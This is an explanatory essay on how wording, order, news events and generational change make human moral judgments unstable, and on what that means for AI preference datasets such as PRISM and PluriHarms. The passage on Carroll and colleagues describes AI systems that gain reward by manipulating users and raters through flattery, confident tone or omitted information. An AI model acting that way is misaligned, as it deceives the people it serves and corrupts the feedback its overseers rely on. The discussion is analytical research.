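*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 people in total, in which how the question was asked changed people's answers to moral dilemmas. Most of the figures here come from the team's 2023 poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*. One comparison was between killing a person directly and brutally to save 100 others and killing a person indirectly to save 5.

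In the matching version, a participant might read that the indirect killing saves 5 people and have to say how many the direct killing must save to be equally right. If the participant writes 20, a direct killing that saves 100 is the better act by that standard. Yet the same participant might pick the indirect killing when asked to choose.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, ran a similar test with cancer programs. One program saved more patients but left them with an unpleasant symptom, while the other saved fewer and removed the symptom. The table shows how often people favored the program that saved more patients.

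| Study | People | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landy and colleagues, choice against matching | 97 | 60% | | 92% |
| Landy and colleagues, rating against matching | 93 | | 53% | 93% |
| Landy and colleagues, same people about two weeks apart | 134 | 54% | 52% | 86% |
| Lemli and Landy, cancer programs | 149 | 57% | 62% | 85% |

Lemli and Landy suggest that matching forces people to weigh one number against another, while choice and rating draw attention to vivid features such as violence or pain. Matching may also attribute views to people that they don't hold. Someone who thinks no number of lives could justify a brutal killing still has to write a number, and the researchers will count a low one as approval.

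The average preference was for saving more lives in every format, so the reversals Landy and colleagues describe happened in individual people. In the third row, the share rose by about 33 points between sessions, so at least a third of the judgments must have reversed. Ordinary occasion noise wouldn't produce such a large shift in one direction.

Choice and rating, the formats that AI developers mostly use, gave similar results. But the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and Lemli and Landy excluded about two-fifths of their online recruits for failing a comprehension check.

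### One at a time or side by side

Moral ratings also depend on whether people see the options together. In the poster's largest study, 305 people rated the same kinds of killing, with higher scores for killings they considered more right. When each person saw only one kind, the direct killing averaged 0.13 and the indirect killing 1.32. When people saw both on one page, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50.

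The gap of 0.09 in the second case is tiny compared with the standard deviation of the ratings, which was almost 3. From these figures, it is safer to say that the preference for indirect killing disappeared than that it reversed. However, Landy and colleagues report the same reversal in a further study in which each person judged the killings both ways.

Seeing two cases together can also change the principle people apply. Barak Corren (2016) studied a pair of dilemmas that people usually judge differently because the harm is intended in one and a side effect in the other. When participants considered the two together, they tended to drop that distinction. Some favored acting in both cases because it saved more lives, and others rejected acting in both.

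*Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. A person's two ratings differed in 62% of the pairs, but a difference of one point was enough to count, and the average difference across all pairs was only about one point. In the retest of sacrificial dilemmas described earlier, 49% of ratings changed after a week even though the dilemma was the same, so some of the 62% is probably occasion noise.

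When the participants judged the cases again, inconsistency fell by 23% on average if they saw the cases one at a time and by 38% if they saw each pair on one screen. It fell by 48% if they were also asked to check their own consistency, but the extra improvement was not statistically significant. Putting the cases together may help because people are bad at spotting their own inconsistencies. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues found that people notice inconsistency more readily in someone else's judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, 2025).

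### When earlier decisions change the case

Earlier decisions can also give people a good reason to judge differently. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) asked 33 people to make 20 choices about a scarce cure in an imaginary epidemic. Each choice was between two plans for treating groups such as caregivers, elderly people and essential workers, and the starting situation varied. When few people had received the cure, participants most often put caregivers first. As more people were cured, participants gave more priority to other groups, including elderly people and those who had followed public health advice.

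With so few participants, Chen and colleagues could not establish statistical significance. Their model also assumes part of the result. The value it assigns to treating a group is:

value = w × min(x, c)

where x is the share of the group already cured, w is the group's importance to the participant, and c is the share at which the participant thinks the group has had enough. Further treatment adds nothing once x reaches c, so a group's priority can fall but never rise. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. One person justified a choice by pointing out that many elderly and medically vulnerable people had already been cured.

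That person was responding to a change in the facts, so this isn't a framing effect. Bostyn and Roets (2022) make the related point that researchers usually present each sacrificial dilemma as if it took place in a separate world, although people might try to balance one decision against another. Most rating tasks give raters no reason to balance their decisions, because refusing to help one user isn't a reason to help the next.

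### How many people changed their answer

In the disease problem, 72% of one group and 22% of another chose the certain option. Because the groups were made up of different people, we can't conclude from the 50-point difference that the wording determined the answer for 50% of people.

Let a be the share of people who would choose the certain option only under the "saved" wording, and b the share who would choose it only under the "die" wording. People who would choose it under both wordings count equally in both groups, so they drop out of the difference:

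a − b = 72% − 22% = 50%

share who would change their answer = a + b = 50% + 2b

If b is zero, half of the people would change their answer. But b could be as high as 22%, in which case a is 72% and 94% of people would change their answer. The experiment is consistent with any share between 50% and 94%. As with disgust, an average difference of zero could also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

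To find the true figure, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021). They argue that comparing separate groups can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues analyzed gave both versions to the same people.

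When the same person answers both versions of a question close together, the first answer can influence the second. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, choices on the second disease problem were closer to an even split than choices on the first, probably because some people tried to stay consistent. If the versions come a week apart, some people will change their answer for reasons unrelated to wording, so a good study would also have a group that sees the same wording twice, to measure how many answers change anyway.

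### From framing to unreliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue that people shouldn't trust their immediate moral judgments without independent support. In outline, the argument is:

1. Moral judgments vary with features that are morally irrelevant, such as wording and order.
2. This variation makes error likely, because contradictory judgments of the same case can't both be right.
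3. Judgments that are likely to be wrong are unreliable.
4. So moral judgments that are subject to framing effects are unreliable.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the second step depends on the size of the effects. If a change of wording altered one judgment in a hundred, the other 99 would stay the same. Across the published results she collected, the average difference between groups was about 20 percentage points, which she takes to mean that about 80% of people would have given the same answer under either frame. Only 4 of the 30 significant effects were larger than 30 points. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified, and 20% is well below that.

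The evidence supports the first premise for some cases. Wording clearly affects people's answers to the disease problem, and order clearly affects their judgments about Switch. Demaree-Cotton expects weaker effects on everyday questions that people have strong views about, but acknowledges that this needs testing. Some of the features may also be relevant. She doubts that changing the person in a dilemma from "Jim" to "you" is only a change of wording, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

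The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording effect should then have been equally strong on the second problem, and it wasn't. This counts against Mandel's explanation, but people might have ignored a real difference in meaning because they wanted to look consistent.

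To put the second premise in numbers, suppose that a share f of people would change their answer with the frame, that each frame is equally common, and that one answer is right. Those people are wrong half of the time, so framing accounts for an error rate of f/2. This rate is 10% using Demaree-Cotton's 20%, and between 25% and 47% for the disease problem. Most framing effects therefore produce error rates well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, though people may be wrong for other reasons too.

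However, Demaree-Cotton's 20% is a minimum because it assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, the same flaw as in reading 50% from the disease problem. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, make this criticism. A judgment may also be exposed to several influences at once, as Demaree-Cotton herself notes. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of changing it, there would be a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one did. She says that nobody had studied how frames combine.

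However, publication bias has probably inflated the published results she used. Her average of 20 points corresponds to an effect of about 0.50 standard deviations on an evenly divided question, and McDonald and colleagues' correction would reduce that average to about 9 points.

The third premise needs a threshold for reliability, which can't be determined from the data. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% is good enough but says her intuition isn't strong. McDonald and colleagues reply that the acceptable amount of error depends on the stakes. The argument is persuasive for hard cases like the disease problem, but it doesn't show that moral judgments are unreliable in general.

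Demaree-Cotton's reply is less reassuring for AI developers than for philosophers. She left out the disease problem because participants say which program they favor, not which is morally right, and she notes that questions about preference seem to produce larger framing effects. Raters who compare two chatbot answers are usually asked which one they prefer. Developers also care about the average of many ratings, and wording can shift that average substantially even if most people would give the same answer under either wording.

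### What a developer can randomize

Order is fairly easy to deal with. If half of the raters see Switch first and half see it second, the average rating is about 3.7. The order effect then adds scatter, which shrinks as the number of raters grows. The average still depends on context, but neither order alone determines it. Developers can swap the positions of two answers on the screen for the same reason.

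A fixed wording is harder to deal with because it affects every label alike. Suppose a developer shows raters like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers only the "saved" version of the disease problem. With 100 raters, about 32% will choose the risky option, with a margin of error of about 9 points. With 10,000, the margin falls to about 1 point, but the result is still 32%, while the "die" wording would have produced 79%.

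If all raters see the same wording and response format, neither retests nor agreement between raters would reveal how these affect the labels. Agreement could even be higher if the wording pushes everyone the same way. To find out how much a wording matters, a developer has to give some raters a different one, as a few harm-rating datasets do with reworded prompts.

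## Current events, lasting changes of view and which judgment to follow

Developers can randomly assign the wording of a question, but not the week's news. To measure how an event affects people's judgments, researchers usually have to wait for one to happen during a survey, then compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after.

Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, reviewed more than 40 studies of this kind. The comparison needs two assumptions. The date of the interview must affect people's answers only through the event, and whether someone answers before or after it must be as good as random. If either assumption fails, the difference includes more than the event's effect:

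average after − average before = event's effect + change in who answers + other changes over time

The people who answer a survey before an event can differ greatly from those who answer after it. Suppose retired people rate their loyalty to the country half a point higher than others do on a five-point scale. Interviewers reach them early because they are often at home, so they make up 40% of the sample before an attack but 20% after it. The average falls by 0.1 points (0.5 × 0.2) without anybody changing their mind. In 18 of 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, Muñoz and colleagues found that people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed later. An event can also change who is willing to take part, as when supporters of a fallen government stop answering surveys.

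Researchers can compare the age, work and region of people interviewed before and after the event, and adjust for differences. They shouldn't adjust for anything the event may have changed, such as support for the governing party after a scandal. They can also keep only the interviews from a few days before and after the event. This reduces the influence of other changes over time, but it leaves fewer people to compare and can miss effects that develop slowly.

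The effects of other events are harder to isolate. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice happened during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a survey from that week would measure the effects of both. The comparison also captures the effects of the government statements and news coverage that follow an attack. This matters less to a developer than to a political scientist, because a developer who wants to know whether August's labels are unusual doesn't need to know whether the attack or the coverage affected them.

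*The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining the method with panel data, in which the same people answer repeatedly. That would remove most differences in who answers before and after the event, except those caused by people dropping out.

### Britain after the London bombings

On July 7, 2005, four bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. *Boosting Belligerence* (Van de Vyver, Houston and colleagues, 2016) compared two nationally representative surveys of Britain, one from about six weeks before the attack and one from a month after it. The surveys used the same methods but different participants, 2,031 in total. The researchers left Muslim participants out of the analysis.

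The table shows the estimated changes for someone clearly to the left or right of the average participant, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel loyal to Britain despite any faults it may have" | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| "There should be equality for all groups in Britain" | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| Negative attitudes to Muslims | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| Negative attitudes to immigrants | +0.22 | +0.03 |

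All four changes among people on the left were statistically significant, and none among people on the right were. Before the attack, people on the left felt slightly less loyal and cared slightly more about equality than people on the right. Both differences disappeared after it. Answers about following rules and protecting the weak did not clearly change in either group.

The margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for the loyalty and equality questions. The shift among people on the left was therefore a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the seasonal swing in binding values. Among raters with mixed politics, the average shift would be about half as large, enough to move an evenly divided yes-or-no item by four or five percentage points.

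Van de Vyver and colleagues measured each value with a single question, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure. The attack may also have changed how people understood the equality question. After a bombing, "all groups" could bring extremist groups to mind, so someone could agree less without caring less about equality. London also won the right to host the Olympics between the surveys, the day before the bombings, which could have made people feel more loyal to Britain.

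Nobody repeated the loyalty and equality questions later, so we don't know how long those shifts lasted. The available evidence on duration is about attitudes to immigrants. The correlation between these attitudes and people's politics fell from 0.19 before the attack to 0.09 after it. It was 0.19 again in another survey that began in August 2005, and still 0.19 in 2008.

Van de Vyver and colleagues interpret this as a return to normal within months. But the August survey had only 289 suitable participants, too few to distinguish 0.19 clearly from 0.09. The 2008 survey had 2,072, so it is safer to say that the political gap had returned within three years. The gap's return doesn't prove that people on the left went back to their old views, since people on the right could have become more hostile instead.

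### Moral judgments during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic lasted longer than an attack and threatened almost everybody, so it should have been a good test of whether danger changes moral values. Vartanova and colleagues retested Americans, expecting the same shift as in London, but didn't find it. Given their margins of error, any rise in support for purity was at most about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

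Three studies from Poland, Britain and the United States retested the same people. Attitudes related to conformity, such as deference to authority and belief in gender stereotypes, rose by about 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations. Acceptance of inequality between groups did not change in the two studies that measured it.

In *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19*, Francis and McNabb (2022) gave 73 people the same 14 sacrificial dilemmas in August 2019, in April 2020 and again that autumn. They found no evidence that people's willingness to sacrifice one person to save several had changed. But with so few participants, they could reliably detect only a change of medium size or larger.

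The same participants condemned some behavior that the pandemic had made dangerous, such as failing to keep a distance from others. Francis and McNabb didn't ask about this in 2019, but hardly anyone then would have called it immoral to stand close to a stranger. If people's view of standing close did change, the change was probably legitimate, because standing close to someone could now kill them.

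*Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Antoniou, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues, 2021) compared answers to 24 dilemmas from 125 older adults in 2014 and 133 different older adults in 2020. Across all 24, the two groups were about equally likely to choose the best overall outcome. But on the eight that involved violating someone's rights, such as giving one person a deadly injection to identify a cure for millions, the 2020 group chose it an average of 0.72 fewer times, a difference of about nine percentage points per dilemma.

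The pandemic is only one possible reason for this difference. Six years separated the two groups, and the researchers had changed the instructions and layout. They also gave the 2014 participants a $20 gift card and the 2020 participants nothing. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) compared separate groups from before and after the pandemic and found no difference in how willing people were to accept harm for the greater good.

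Some changes in values during the pandemic faded quickly. In a Polish study, *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Bojanowska and colleagues asked adults about their values nine months before the first lockdown and again two and four weeks into it. Security and caring for others had become more important by the second week but were back to about their earlier level by the fourth. Humility, tolerance and following rules were still more important in the fourth week than before the lockdown, and pleasure was still less important.

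The Polish study ended too soon to show how long those remaining changes lasted. The season may also have contributed to them. The first round was in about June, close to a low point in the cycle that Hohm and colleagues found in Americans' binding values, and the second was in late March, close to a peak.

Individuals' values can change even when the average stays the same. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) tested the same Italians in the summer of 2020 and again at the peak of the second wave that November. Average values did not change, but some people's values changed more than others'. People who had lost income since the pandemic began were more likely to attach greater importance to conservation values, which include security and tradition.

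UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that Americans' views on whether political violence is justified were fairly stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025, despite "intense political strain". This is evidence against a lasting change, but it doesn't rule out brief reactions to particular events, because a yearly survey would miss a shift that faded within a month.

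The clearest shifts concerned the subject of the event, such as loyalty to Britain after an attack there. Developers should therefore expect news to change ratings of related items more than it changes raters' general strictness. An attack could change how raters judge posts about immigration without changing how they rate tax advice.

### Age, generation and date

A population's moral views can also change because younger people replace older ones. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018) studied this in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* with three comparisons. Each holds one factor constant and leaves two possible explanations for any difference.

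| Comparison | Finding | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People of different ages at the same time | Older people accepted sacrifice less | Age or generation |
| The same people eight years apart | No overall change | Age or date |
| People of the same age at different times | The more recent group accepted sacrifice more | Generation or date |

Hannikainen and colleagues conclude that younger generations are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. According to their paper, as quoted in the Irish Times article *Would you kill one person to save five?*, the rise began with people born in about the 1960s and accelerated among those born after 1990.

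Age, generation and date are hard to separate because the date always equals a person's birth year plus their age. Let A be the effect of being a year older, C the effect of being born a year later, and P the effect of each passing year on everybody. If these effects are steady, the comparisons estimate:

a person one year older, on the same date: A − C

the same person one year later: A + P

a person of the same age one year later: C + P

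The last line is the second minus the first, so the three comparisons give only two independent equations for three unknowns. The results show that A − C is negative, A + P is about zero and C + P is positive. They fit a purely generational change, with C positive and both A and P zero. They would also fit if generation had no effect, people accepted sacrifice less as they aged, and society accepted it more at the same rate. The two changes would cancel out in the people who answered twice.

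The generational explanation is more plausible because it doesn't require this coincidence. The acceleration after 1990 could also support it. If surveys from different years show the acceleration starting at the same birth year, ageing is an unlikely cause, because an effect that starts at a certain age would appear at a later birth year in each new survey.

This affects what a developer can learn from retests. A developer who kept the same raters for eight years might find no drift in their ratings, even as the population's average view moved away from the raters'. One who hired new 25-year-olds every year might see the ratings drift although no rater had changed their mind. Such drift changes whose views the dataset represents, but it isn't an error in anyone's judgment.

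### Earlier, latest, average or considered

When a person's judgment changes, a developer has to decide which version the model should learn. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people don't need a reason to order pasta one day and pizza the next. But they would probably criticize someone who, without a reason, called capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare an unexplained change in someone's moral judgment to a disagreement between two equally competent people. Since the same person made both judgments, there is no reason to trust one more than the other, unless something distorted the person's judgment on one of the occasions. But philosophers generally welcome a change that follows from new reasons. Keswani and colleagues likewise argue that which judgment to follow depends on why the judgment changed.

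Three invented cases show how the options differ. A rater gives a harm score of 70 to a request for help reading a partner's messages, then 40 when tired at the end of a shift. Another rater gives 10 to an answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar to clean a bathroom, then 80 after learning that the mixture releases chlorine gas. In the third case, the public's average score for a post calling for fewer legal protections for a religious minority drops from 60 to 45 in the month after an attack.

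| Judgment the model follows | Tired rater | Rater who learned a fact | Shaken public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Latest | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Average | 55 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Endorsed on reflection | Probably close to 70 | 80 | Disputed |

Following the earlier judgment protects people from later pressure, which they sometimes want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But a judgment isn't more reliable just because it came first. The tired rater could have been tired the first time, and the earlier score for the bleach answer would teach a model to give dangerous advice.

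The latest judgment reflects everything the person has learned, and following it respects what they want now. If Alice later asks for fast food, refusing could be disrespectful. Some training methods give recent choices more weight for similar reasons. The argument is weaker for changes within a few weeks. Most of the spontaneous changes in Rehren's data reversed, so a later answer over that period is hardly more likely than an earlier one to be the person's settled view.

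Averaging works well for occasion noise. If each rating contains independent noise of the same size, averaging n ratings reduces the noise by a factor of √n. But averaging makes no sense for the bleach answer, because the rater never thought its harm was 45 and would now reject that score. After an attack, the average depends on when the developer collected the labels. If a quarter of them came from the month after the attack, the score for the post would be about 56.

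The remaining option is to follow the judgment the person would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. This resembles *reflective equilibrium*, the philosophical method of adjusting one's principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This option handles the first two cases well, since a rested rater would probably reject the score they gave when tired, and an informed rater would keep their new one.

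But somebody has to decide what counts as good reflection. Some people might decide that fear made them unfair to the minority, while others might say that the attack taught them about a real danger. It helps to ask whether the new information bears on the item. An attack can be a good reason to expect more attacks, but it is little reason to think that people who had nothing to do with it should lose legal protections. On that view, the score of 60 is the better one to follow, although people who think the protections make attacks easier would disagree.

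A developer can approximate this standard by waiting until another day, then showing raters their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by and why. But the reply is also just a single judgment made on one occasion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that encouraging people to reflect did not reduce the effect of wording on their judgments.

Reflection is still the best of the four standards because it is the only one that accounts for why the judgment changed. Averaging is a sensible default when nothing suggests a cause. The date alone is a poor reason to prefer the earlier or the latest answer.

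### The missing reason

All of this assumes that a developer can find out why a judgment changed. Keswani and colleagues couldn't distinguish fatigue from learning in the kidney choices, and they describe this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone. A rating that falls from 70 to 40 looks the same in the data whether the rater was tired, heard a good argument or had just watched the news.

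Carroll and colleagues illustrate a similar point. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories that he doesn't want to see, and seeing them makes him want to. Most people would object to this. Suppose the system instead encouraged Bob to take up exercise that he disliked at first and later enjoyed. The numbers describing his preferences could be identical in both cases, yet this influence would seem welcome.

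How long a change lasts is useful but not decisive evidence about its cause. Prejudice can last for decades, while a rater can forget about the chlorine gas by next month. Keswani and colleagues also recommend asking people for the reasons behind their choices. That would help with the bleach answer, where the rater can name the fact that mattered. It would help less with the tired rater, who may not notice that tiredness affected the score and may invent a reason for it.

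### When an AI system changes the preferences it learns

The cause of a change can also be the AI system itself. In the example of Bob, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, because he dislikes them, and +100 each time after that. The total after n times is:

total = −100 + 100(n − 1)

The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system that maximizes Bob's approval at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar incentive.

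They think standard RLHF is closer to following a person's final judgment, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model can then earn more reward by changing the rater's mind through flattery, a confident tone or leaving out information. In the bleach case, the rater's score rose because of a true fact. A persuasive but false reassurance could lower it again, and the reward model would treat both changes alike.

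Following people's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns from a user, Charlie, at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns and make it harder for him to change. Collecting new data won't necessarily help, because Charlie may by then ask for the same encouragement.

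A system that follows a person's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one allows a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. They conclude there may be no simple solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

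The argument is theoretical and relies on small examples. It shows that training can reward influence, but not how often real models learn to exert it. Training a model to consider only its next reply rules out influence that takes many conversations, but not flattery, which can work in a single reply.

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. If those people then worked as raters, their labels would seem to confirm the chatbot's principles. Retests would show stable views, and raters who had used the same chatbot might agree with one another more.

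To detect this, a developer would need to know what the raters would have thought without the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues likewise define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with and without the system. Randomly assigning some raters to avoid the chatbot for a few weeks would provide such a comparison, but it couldn't undo any influence from before the study.

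## What repeated and reworded items show in preference datasets

Most of the evidence on unstable judgments comes from psychology experiments. Developers rarely repeat a question on purpose when collecting ratings, but some datasets contain accidental repeats or near-repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in PRISM and PluriHarms. They concluded that raters often contradict themselves and that less consistent raters are more lenient about harm. Both conclusions are weaker than they look, mainly because many of the comparisons involved items that a careful rater might score differently.

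### Searching for repeats

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people held with 21 AI models between November 22 and December 22, 2023. A participant typed an opening message, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant never saw. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message, and the participant rated both.

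*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design, in which 100 people rated the harm in the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help trafficking children.

To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They compared the embeddings with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. The lower threshold was necessary because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice.

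Raters can't reliably put an unnumbered slider in exactly the same place twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent only if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's paired scores. It is also well above the ordinary imprecision of the slider. Kirk and colleagues found that when one person rated identical answers to the same message, the scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8.

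| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

### Different answers to the same message

The figures for PRISM don't fit together. If 80% of the pairs differ by 14 points at most, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 63 points on average for the overall average to be 23.7. Yet the inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differed by only 35 points on average.

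Their appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The average difference and the median rater's share probably come from this larger set.

Most of the larger set probably consists of different answers to the same message. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of answers to opening messages in PRISM, and a search that matched only the prompts would pick up all of them. People are supposed to give different answers different scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that a participant's highest and lowest scores for the answers to an opening message were typically 52 points apart. This leaves little support for the claim that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of their similar pairs.

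The 19.9% has the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other pairs, the answers may have deserved different scores even if their embeddings were close. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, and had no significant correlation with their ratings of similarity in form. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

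### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points. They sorted the pairs into four types, based on the kind of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference.

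| Type | Cases | What the rater is doing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Answering without having a preference | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Forming a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | Misreading the answer or misunderstanding the task | An answer that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
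| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Expressing a real view that is still forming | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The distinction is useful because a developer could discard non-attitudes, ask a clearer question where raters construct their preferences, fix the interface that produces artifacts, and keep genuine preferences.

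But two scores alone can't show which type a case is. The rater who gave the geocaching answer 15 may have misread it, which would make the case an artifact. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they were interpreting the cases and that other researchers might sort some differently. They support their scheme by noting that all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based cases were. However, they had used the kind of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude, so they were likely to find this pattern.

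Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content. Whatever the right explanation for the others, they reveal little about moral ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues' assumption that the two ratings in a pair came from different times is also doubtful for most pairs. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that they rated both before choosing one. The model could produce the same text twice, so a participant could rate two identical answers on the same screen. Several of the published examples fit this explanation. In one, the participant thanks the model for "very helpful advice", and the reply mentions tips on investing money. Few people would type that exact sentence in two separate conversations and get the same reply.

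The greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100 must have appeared on more than one screen, because no screen showed three answers from the same model. The rater may have scored the same thing differently at different times.

A rater who sees two identical answers side by side may score them far apart without changing their mind, either by picking one at random and marking the other down or by moving only one of the sliders. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. Those four cases would then be measurement artifacts, although Ghafouri and colleagues classified only one of them that way. PRISM records the conversation and turn for every rating, so anyone with the data could check in how many of the 44 pairs both answers appeared on the same screen.

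These 44 pairs are also unusual because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. Kirk and colleagues examined a different set of 44 cases, with gaps of any size, in which a participant rated identical answers to the same message, usually from two closely related models. In three-quarters of these cases, the scores were within about 6 points of each other.

### Prompts with different wording

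The 673 PluriHarms comparisons involve only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. In one of those four, a prompt asking how a school records and shares grades had an average harm score of 28, while a prompt asking what personal details the school keeps about its 8th-grade students averaged 51.

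The 35.7% rate counts a rater as inconsistent for scoring the second prompt 20 points higher than the first, which is a reasonable distinction. Figures in the appendix imply that in 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a higher score, as expected. Without those cases, the rate is about 20%.

The rate also depends heavily on the cutoff. In a looser set of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs, 37% differed by at least 15 points, but only 15% differed by at least twice the standard deviation of the rater's own differences.

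The three pairs that were meant to be equivalent are more informative.

| Request | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied, and what | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

Similar numbers of raters gave very different scores to the two wordings of the reactor request and to those of the app request. Rewording the reactor request moved the average score by 15 points, so hiring more raters would not remove the difference, but for the app request the increases and decreases cancelled out. Some of those changes may be occasion noise, but no rater saw the same wording twice, so there is no way to tell how many.

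The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent either. The first asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the second asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output". Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each of several thousand starting prompts, with the versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They kept up to two versions of each starting prompt in the dataset, so two very similar prompts are probably versions of the same one, written to differ in harm. A careful rater might see the first reactor prompt as somewhat worse, but this hardly justifies one rater's 100-point gap between them.

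Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs of harm prompts. The average rating differed significantly between the two wordings for one pair but not for the other. Both studies used so few prompts that the framing experiments in psychology remain much better evidence that wording affects moral judgments. PluriHarms adds an example from the kind of data developers use.

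### Are less consistent raters more lenient?

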